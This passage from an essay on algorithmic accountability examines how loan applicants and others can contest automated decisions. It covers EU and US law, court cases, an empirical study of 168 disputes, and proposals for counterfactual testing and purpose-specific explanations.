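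The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the loan applicant a more valuable right, which is to challenge the data behind a refusal. If the refusal rests on a credit report, the lender must name the bureau that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. The bureau must usually investigate within 30 days and delete whatever it cannot verify. An applicant who found someone else's late payment on the report could dispute it without understanding the lender's model.

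Stewart regards this as one of the most developed explanation regimes in the world but objects that consumers cannot verify the lender's reasoning, either by confirming that it calculated their debt-to-income ratio correctly or by testing whether removing a disputed entry would change the decision. Stewart understates how much a person can learn from the credit report but is right that they cannot test the effect of removing an entry. The statute requires the bureau to correct its file but does not require the lender to reconsider the refusal, so the applicant has to apply again.

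State laws have begun to connect explanation with correction and appeal. Colorado's statute on high-risk AI, as passed in 2024, required organisations to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct false data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the statute in 2025, so the original text is better evidence of what lawmakers thought people needed than of Colorado lenders' current duties.

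California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 that gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. The rules entitle people to information about the logic of an automated decision and how it led to the result. They let people opt out of some automated decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn them. California's privacy law largely exempts data that federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy statutes cover, so the rules should help rejected job applicants more than borrowers.

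New York City took a different approach in Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. Stewart points out that a rejected applicant can do little with the average result of an audit.

For the loan applicant, the main European and federal American rules compare as follows:

| Law | What the applicant can get | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The file and a true account of how the lender used it | Any defence of the lender's rule |
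| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal | A standard for deciding who is right |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | A right to contest the refusal |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons | How or why each reason counted |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The credit report and correction of mistakes | A new decision by the lender |

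### Two disputes over secret scores

Courts have reached different results when people challenged scores they could not check. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the Wisconsin judge had consulted COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he had seen his scores and could check the answers and the criminal record behind them. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. But the court held that a score may not determine a sentence, and that any report that includes one must warn the judge, among other things, that the method is secret.

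This resembles the view of Babic and colleagues that good independent reasons can justify a decision whatever else influenced it. Both have the weakness that a judge who has already seen a high score cannot easily know what he would have decided without it.

Teachers in Houston fared better in 2017, when a federal judge ruled that they could go to trial on their claim that the school district had denied them due process. The district rated them with scores that could lead to dismissal, and they had no meaningful way to make sure that the scores were right. The scores came from a program owned by the software company SAS, which kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district. The district wrote in its own guidance that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everybody, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

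The judge reasoned that if a public body uses secret algorithms in a way that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy, so he did not propose making SAS disclose its program. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. Under Vredenburgh's argument, institutions that cannot explain their models also have the option of ending the policies that rely on them.

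The two rulings can be reconciled because both courts asked whether the person had a fair chance to find and correct a mistake, not whether they understood the model. Loomis could check his inputs, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. A Houston teacher's score was calculated from many pupils' test results by a method nobody in the district could inspect, and it could be a major factor in a dismissal. Both cases involved public bodies. The constitutional right to due process does not bind a private lender, so the loan applicant would have to rely on statutes.

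### What separated winners from losers in 168 cases

Stewart looked for a pattern in 168 disputes between 2012 and 2025, most of them American. They concerned employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and online platforms. He found them through legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and campaigners' lists. For each one, he recorded how much evidence about the system the claimants had obtained and whether they won.

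| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, claimants with at least some evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. That one win was in a 2021 dispute over California's unemployment benefits. The state had locked many people out of their accounts, and reversed this because of public anger and pressure from legislators.

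Stewart compared cases by how fully the organisation had explained its decision. Among claimants who had evidence, 34 of 36 won after a detailed explanation, 34 of 37 after a partial one and 33 of 35 after none. The four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost. He concludes that being able to verify a decision matters far more than what the organisation says about it.

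His five ways for a challenge to fail, listed in the previous section, fit these laws quite well. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and the American duty to give reasons address *opacity*. Someone who has the reasons but cannot test them has an *explanation without evidence*. A worker whose contract sends all disputes to private arbitration may have *evidence without a forum*. Article 22(3) can leave people with a *forum without standards*, since it does not say when a challenge should succeed. Someone whose credit report is corrected but whose loan decision stays the same has *standards without remedies*.

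Stewart judges that lack of evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 disputes and opacity in only 7%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the table, in which claimants had some evidence in 140 cases. At least 98 disputes must therefore appear in both counts, and partial access to evidence might explain some of them. Stewart accepts that the 7% figure is a poor measure of how common opacity is, because people who never learn why they were refused rarely sue.

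### Two gates

Stewart describes a successful lawsuit as passing through two gates. The first is procedural, and the claimant must be able to get evidence about the system. The second concerns liability, and the law must provide a remedy if the evidence shows what the claimant alleges. He argues that people should lose because the evidence or the law is against them, not because they could not afford to get the evidence.

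Stewart's examples of cases that failed at the second gate are six lawsuits against online platforms, including *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*. He codes all six as having full access to evidence and says they failed because of Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Courts dismissed these six suits at an early stage, when judges assume for the sake of argument that the claimant's allegations are true, and did not examine the algorithms in detail. *Twitter v. Taamneh* was decided under an anti-terrorism statute, and the Supreme Court expressly declined to apply Section 230 in *Gonzalez*. The cases show that better evidence is useless if the law recognises no claim, and a new right to evidence would have made no difference to these six. They also suggest that courts often consider the legal question before the evidence, because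 an American court can dismiss a case on legal grounds before the claimant has any right to the other side's documents.

### How much the figures can support

Stewart does not claim that access to evidence caused people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants drop cases when the evidence doesn't support them, and judges may order disclosure in cases they already find convincing. Money also matters, as government agencies had evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people who represented themselves or hired private lawyers had it in 23 of 32. A party with a strong case and good lawyers would tend to obtain evidence and win, even if the evidence added little.

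The way Stewart coded access makes the problem worse. In borderline cases, he counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised people over 50, and as having no access if they could say only that it was biased. Specific claims are more likely to succeed anyway, so his definitions create part of the difference between the groups.

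Stewart's definitions also blur the line between explanation and evidence, on which his conclusion depends. Partial access includes having an individual risk score or the factors a lender must disclose when refusing credit. But disclosed factors are an explanation, and Stewart says elsewhere that they provide no evidence. Loomis had seen his scores, so he had partial access by the same definition, but Stewart codes him as having none.

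In some cases, the success was getting the evidence itself. He records CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet as a success with full access, although she went to court because the company would not tell her how it had assessed her. He records cases in which courts ordered the disclosure of DNA-analysis software, or of an algorithm for assigning Italian teachers to schools, in the same way. These cases cannot show that access leads to success, because access was the success. In the Houston lawsuit, which is not on his list, lack of access helped the teachers, whose claim could go ahead because they could not check their scores.

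The study also has very few cases without access, and it counts them inconsistently. One table has 11 resolved cases of this kind, another has 13, and the full list of disputes has 14, of which claimants won one. The full list also has 101 resolved cases with access, of which claimants won 94. The discrepancies hardly change the percentages, but the reasons for the 13 losses in cases without access matter more. Three were claims by Uber and Lyft drivers that failed because their contracts required arbitration, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. These claimants lacked a forum, and it is unclear that evidence would have helped them.

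The successes are a mixed group too. Stewart counts any settlement of at least $50,000 as a success, though a company may pay that much to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. In many of the disputes, nobody was trying to get a decision reversed. These include a case about facial recognition without consent, a settlement over hidden delivery fees, and action against a company that had falsely advertised a "robot lawyer". Stewart also coded all the cases alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he reached the same answer about access in 47, but his consistency doesn't show that another researcher would have agreed with him.

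The study is therefore useful as a collection of disputes, but it does not reliably estimate how much evidence improves a person's chances. The argument about fairness does not depend on the study's percentages. A claimant who cannot check a score has no fair chance of proving it wrong, and the Houston ruling rests on that point without any statistics.

### A right to test the system

Stewart calls his proposed right to test a system with altered inputs *counterfactual interrogation*. It would work as follows:

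1. A person who has received an adverse decision has 30 days to ask for access.
2. The organisation provides a test version of the model that made the decision. If it has not kept that model, a reviewer presumes in the person's favour.
3. The person can submit up to 50 altered files and see the score for each. A standard set of tests for characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability would use 10 to 15 of these.
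4. A large enough change in the score gives the person grounds for appeal.
5. The organisation must then justify the difference.

A change is large enough if it turns a rejection into an acceptance or moves the person more than 15 percentile points up or down the ranking. Smaller shifts count for people close to the threshold, as do three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination. Stewart admits these numbers are provisional. He chose 15 points partly because informal tests suggested that scores can vary by 2 to 5 points when nothing relevant has changed.

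The fifth step sets this apart from most of the laws above, because a fact about how the model behaves leads to a duty to justify that behaviour. The person only has to show behaviour that needs justifying and does not have to prove discrimination.

In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the Commission's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. This test gave her evidence of age discrimination without any explanation of the software, but she had to submit a false application to run it. A legal right to test would make that unnecessary.

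Stewart's example is less clear-cut. Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 for an engineering job that requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which certainly warrants an explanation. But the altered file still lists 25 years of experience, so it describes somebody who started work long before graduating, and the model may respond oddly to it. She also scores 0.69 after replacing two older technologies on her CV with newer ones, but an employer could reasonably say that these are different skills. Stewart would leave such disagreements to the person hearing the appeal, which is sensible, but it means that many tests will lead to disputes they can't resolve.

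Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart compares this to cars that detect an emissions test. The models that Slack and colleagues built to deceive LIME and SHAP worked in much the same way. Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test files differently. Without such checks, passing the test would be weak evidence that the model was fair.

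The test would prove that the late-payment entry decided the loan application, but not that the entry was false. To prove that, the applicant would need the credit bureau's record of whose account it was. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 15 of the GDPR already provide ways to request this record.

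## What an explanation should achieve

The credit bureau's record could show the applicant that the late payment belongs to someone else. It would not show them how much debt to pay off before applying again, or help a regulator decide whether the lender's threshold is fair. Some proposals therefore still require explanations, but judge each one by whether it enables a particular recipient to do a particular thing. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), which approaches the design of explanations through "who, what and how", warns that explanations can mislead people whose needs they don't fit.

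Even the short notices that American lenders send to people they refuse are meant to reveal discrimination, expose mistakes in the data, and show people how to get a better decision (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024, *Feature Responsiveness Scores*). The table covers more purposes for the loan case.

| Purpose | Who receives the information | What it must contain | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
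| Planning a future application | The applicant | Which changes would be enough, and how large they must be | People who make the changes and reapply get the loan |
| Contesting the refusal | The applicant, an adviser and the reviewer | The late payment, the name on the account, who reported it, and the score without it | People with false entries in their files find them and get wrong refusals reversed |
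| Checking the score before refusing | The loan officer | The records behind each entry that lowered the score | Officers catch more wrong scores without rejecting more right ones |
| Justifying the system to the public | Borrowers, campaigners, legislators and the regulator | The target, data, threshold and error rates, with reasons for each choice | Outsiders can confirm the figures and identify who loses from each choice, and the reasons survive their objections |
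| Finding and repairing faults | Developers and auditors | The model as it was at the time, its inputs, and a history of corrections | They find faults planted in a copy of the system, and repaired faults do not return |

A lender could run most of these tests with files whose errors it already knows. The test for public justification is the exception, because people may still disagree about whether a reason has survived an objection. *Design publicity*, described earlier, specifies what to publish but can't settle that disagreement.

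Repair is also difficult. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, which slowed cars on the motorway. Anyone can guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but most faults are subtler. Even when engineers know the cause, they can often do little except retrain the model on different data, so an explanation that satisfies them may not lead to a repair.

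### Advice that works when people follow it

Cheon and colleagues tested whether the usual explanations help people plan. They trained models on three lending datasets. For each person the models refused, they listed the four entries that SHAP or LIME ranked highest and checked whether changing just one of them could have got the person approved. For a simple model trained on FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such entry.

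These figures make the methods look worse than they are. For 59% of the people refused, no single change would have helped, because some had to change several things at once and others could do nothing. Among the remaining 41%, SHAP listed a useful entry for just over half and LIME for fewer than one in five.

Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each entry by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the applicant with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one. The number of loans therefore scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that entry scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

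This method helps people plan what to change, but it could fail badly at helping them contest a decision. If the lender classed past payments as something the applicant can't change, the list would name only high debt and leave out any error in the payment record. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whom no change would help, and alerting developers or regulators instead. That would spare people useless advice, but some of them might have recognised a false entry if they had seen an explanation.

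Explanations written by language models can fail in a similar way. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it already owns a suitable home, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home. The loan applicant would have the same problem if the lender's threshold were 0.65, because fixing only one entry would leave the score at 0.55 or 0.60.

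Arunkumar V tested 20 language models, mostly on cases where several rules applied. Of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% cited nothing a person could change to get a different result. Checking whether the reasons were true identified these failures no better than chance, but asking a strong language model whether acting on the explanation would work did identify them. The most capable models gave usable explanations in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons.

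The cases were random combinations of facts under seven sets of rules, so they don't show how often real applicants get bad advice. An explanation can also pass this test by listing everything a person could change, but a list of 200 entries would be little help. The test therefore also has to penalise irrelevant entries.

Some critics reject advice as the goal of explanations because of the risk of explanation hacking. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that explanations should aim at understanding instead. But "understanding" is too vague to test unless we specify what it should enable the person receiving the explanation to do.

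### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman's proposal is to require an explanation of the final decision, whether or not anyone can explain the model. An organisation could still use an opaque model, as long as a person can give reasons for the decision without referring to its output. Buijsman would avoid systems whose output closely resembles the decision itself, such as a model that recommends refusing a loan to an officer who must then agree or disagree. He gives three examples of better roles:

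- *Suggesting tests.* A system for sepsis proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
- *Looking independently.* In a Swedish trial of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan separately, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either saw signs of cancer, the woman had further tests.
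- *Approving easy cases.* A health insurer automatically pays claims that score highly. The rest go to an employee who assesses them without AI assistance.

*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) uses the word *pre-conclusive* for tools, like the sepsis system, that help people reason before they reach a conclusion. Such a tool can still influence the conclusion. If it never suggests a test for a rare infection, the doctor may give a good explanation of her diagnosis without mentioning the infection she missed.

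The insurer's arrangement is the easiest to apply to lending. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, the model would approve 8,000 and send the other 2,000 to loan officers, who would see the files but not the scores. Of those 2,000 applicants, 200 would repay. Suppose the officers approve 150 of those 200, along with 90 people who would default. The number of good borrowers refused falls from 200 to 50, and everyone refused can ask a loan officer why.

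If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses 360 units from the change and gains 150. The officers would also need 1,000 hours, at half an hour per file. A lender interested only in profit would therefore have little reason to adopt this arrangement voluntarily.

It also works only where approving one person doesn't mean rejecting another. If an employer has ten jobs and lets a model fill all ten automatically, a careful human review of the other applicants comes too late. The same problem arises in allocating kidneys and university places.

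### Whether the reasons are the officer's own

Even if the score is hidden, an officer who knows how the arrangement works can tell that every file on her desk scored badly. Since 90% of those applicants would default, she could refuse them all without reading their files and usually be right. She could then find a respectable reason in each file, but it would only rationalise a decision she had already based on the model's score.

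The lender could make the model's decisions harder to guess by mixing in 2,000 files that the model had approved, and lending to those applicants whatever the officers decided. About 47% of the 4,000 files would then come from applicants who would default, so the officers would have to read the files. This would also double their work.

Officers' stated reasons are weak evidence that they decided independently. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment on persuasion by AI in which participants mostly gave personal or practical reasons for their choices, such as brand loyalty, and mentioned the AI less often. They may have thought for themselves, or the AI may have influenced them in ways they did not notice or report.

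An experiment could separate these possibilities. The lender would give officers identical files and tell half the officers, chosen at random, that the model advised refusal. If those officers refused more people but gave the same kinds of reasons as the others, their stated reasons would be leaving out the model's influence. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) suggests that showing officers the model's reasoning could make things worse. It would be safer to have officers write down their reasons before they see anything from the model.

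A rationalised decision can still be justified if the reasons are true and sufficient. But then the lender can't count the officer's agreement as a second opinion, which is much of the reason for having her there.

Real independence from the model would not be enough for the loan applicant either. An officer who had never heard of the model might still refuse the loan because the file shows high debt and a late payment, and she would be relying on the same false entry. Buijsman's proposal gives the applicant someone to argue with, but the officer still has to check the file with the applicant.

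### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor doubts that opaque systems can supply reasons, and would largely stop asking for them and judge the systems by what they do. Taylor compares this approach to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists think. On this view, if a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, that justifies a political response, whatever produced the result.

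The proposal is strongest for harms to society as a whole. If a video site's recommendations spread conspiracy theories, a regulator can act without first getting an explanation of the algorithm. Outcomes can also reveal many kinds of unfairness between groups, as they did with the healthcare program.

Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can provide the other things people want from explanations, including control over their own lives. Outcomes might be more useful here than this suggests. A lender could report that, of 500 people who paid off a certain amount of debt and reapplied, 400 got the loan. That would help an applicant plan without revealing anything about the model. But it would not help someone contest a refusal, because an overall result cannot show whether a late payment in that person's file is really theirs.

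Judging only outcomes could also reward secrecy. Taylor thinks it reasonable to stop asking a company for its reasons while it keeps them hidden, and to start again if it becomes more open. A lender that could explain its rules but prefers not to would then face fewer questions than a competitor that explains its rules. Regulators should judge outcomes and also require the reasons a lender can give.

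### Explanations that include society

Outcomes can show that a system is harming people without showing what to change. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that the information needed to fix the system is sometimes outside the model. A *socio-structural explanation* describes how institutions, social norms and the distribution of resources contribute to a model's output.

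In an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her exam is the best and the teacher has allowed only one. The obvious explanation, that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam, is not enough, because other students may have done that too.

Their hiring example is closer to an algorithmic decision. A model keeps recommending men for senior jobs, and SHAP attributes this to their longer leadership experience. Auditors then discover that the model subtracts 0.1 for each year of a career gap. In this invented case, 40% of the women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. The penalty lowers women's scores by an average of 0.10 and men's by 0.01. The structural part of the explanation is that society expects women to do most of the childcare.

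Explaining both the model's penalty for career gaps and why women have more of them suggests repairs that a list of important entries would not, such as limiting the credit for continuous work or adding successful executives with career gaps to the training data. A developer can easily confirm the penalty by changing the gaps and rerunning the model. Claims about why women have more gaps require evidence about society, and a developer could get them wrong. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such explanations require sociological expertise and are not always useful.

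Their main real example is the healthcare program that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A technical explanation would probably show that cost was important, but not why low costs were a poor sign of good health. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault without a structural explanation, but knowing that unequal access to care caused it helps developers expect the same fault in other programs that rely on spending data.

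Structural explanations do less for individuals. Suppose one postcode has more defaults because its largest employer closed. A regulator could use this explanation to judge whether lenders should consider postcodes, but the applicant would still not know whose late payment was in the file.

### The Information Commissioner's six types

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, already asks organisations to explain much more than the model. Its *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation, which organisations can combine to suit the decision and the audience.

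| Type | What the lender would explain | Main use in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the model produced a score of 0.35 and how that led to a refusal | Planning and contesting |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Contesting |
| Data | Which entries the lender used and where they came from | Contesting |
| Fairness | How the lender tested for bias and how it treated similar applicants | Justifying and contesting |
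| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | Justifying and checking |
| Impact | What a refusal means for the applicant, and how the system affects society | Deciding whether to apply, and justifying |

Only the rationale explanation gives the reasons for the output. The applicant could do without it, because the data explanation would show the late payment and its source, and the responsibility explanation would identify where to send a complaint. This is good evidence that "explainability" is too narrow a term for what people need.

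Most of the rival proposals also fit within the list. When a person makes the final decision with a model's help, the ICO expects the organisation to explain how and why that person reached it, which is close to Buijsman's requirement. Taylor's outcomes come under fairness, performance and impact. Part of Smart and Kasirzadeh's proposal comes under fairness, where developers should look for structural biases in what they choose to predict.

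The ICO is less clear about how to tell whether an explanation has worked. The purposes it lists for explanations include helping people challenge decisions and change their behaviour, which organisations can test, but also trust and reassurance. A lender's explanation could fully reassure an applicant even though the false late payment remains in the file.

### When purposes conflict

Information that is useful to one recipient can be useless or harmful to another. The ICO recommends different levels of detail for staff, the people affected and auditors. An auditor may need every input, the saved model and thousands of past decisions, while the American consumer regulator recommends giving a refused borrower no more than four reasons. Suppose twelve entries lowered someone's score, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the twelve, is false. A letter listing the four that lowered it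 most would have only a one-in-three chance of including the false entry. Listing all 200 entries in the file would guarantee that it appeared, but many people would stop reading before they reached it.

A single explanation for everyone would be either too short for the auditor or too long for the applicant. The lender can avoid most of this conflict by sending the applicant a short letter with a link to the full file, in which it marks the entries that lowered the score. The auditor can have separate access to everything else.

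Planning and gaming are harder to separate. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *improvement*, which makes a person better qualified, from *gaming*, which changes only the prediction. In its example, an employer's model favours software engineers who have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree teaches people something, but they can easily fake GitHub activity with a tool that posts automatic updates every day.

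Advice to be more active on GitHub can therefore stop working when enough people follow it. Suppose 100 applicants are very active and 80 of them are good programmers. If 300 poor programmers install the tool, only 80 of the 400 active applicants are good, and the employer retrains its model to ignore GitHub. People who followed the advice then gain nothing, and the 80 good programmers lose the advantage their activity gave them.

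König and colleagues recommend advising people to change only things that make them better qualified. In their experiments, this kind of advice kept working after retraining under a wide range of conditions, while ordinary counterfactual explanations often did not. But giving such advice requires knowing what causes what. A lender can be fairly confident that paying off debt makes a loan easier to repay, and that moving the debt to an account the lender can't see does not, but with 200 entries to judge, the lender would often be guessing.

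Limiting advice to causes is sensible, but limiting the whole explanation to them would hide other entries that lowered the score, including ones the applicant has grounds to dispute. The lender should therefore separate its advice from its explanation of the refusal. The risk of gaming can justify limits on how many hypothetical changes a person may test. It is a weak reason to withhold the file, because learning that the file contains someone else's late payment doesn't help the applicant fake a good record.
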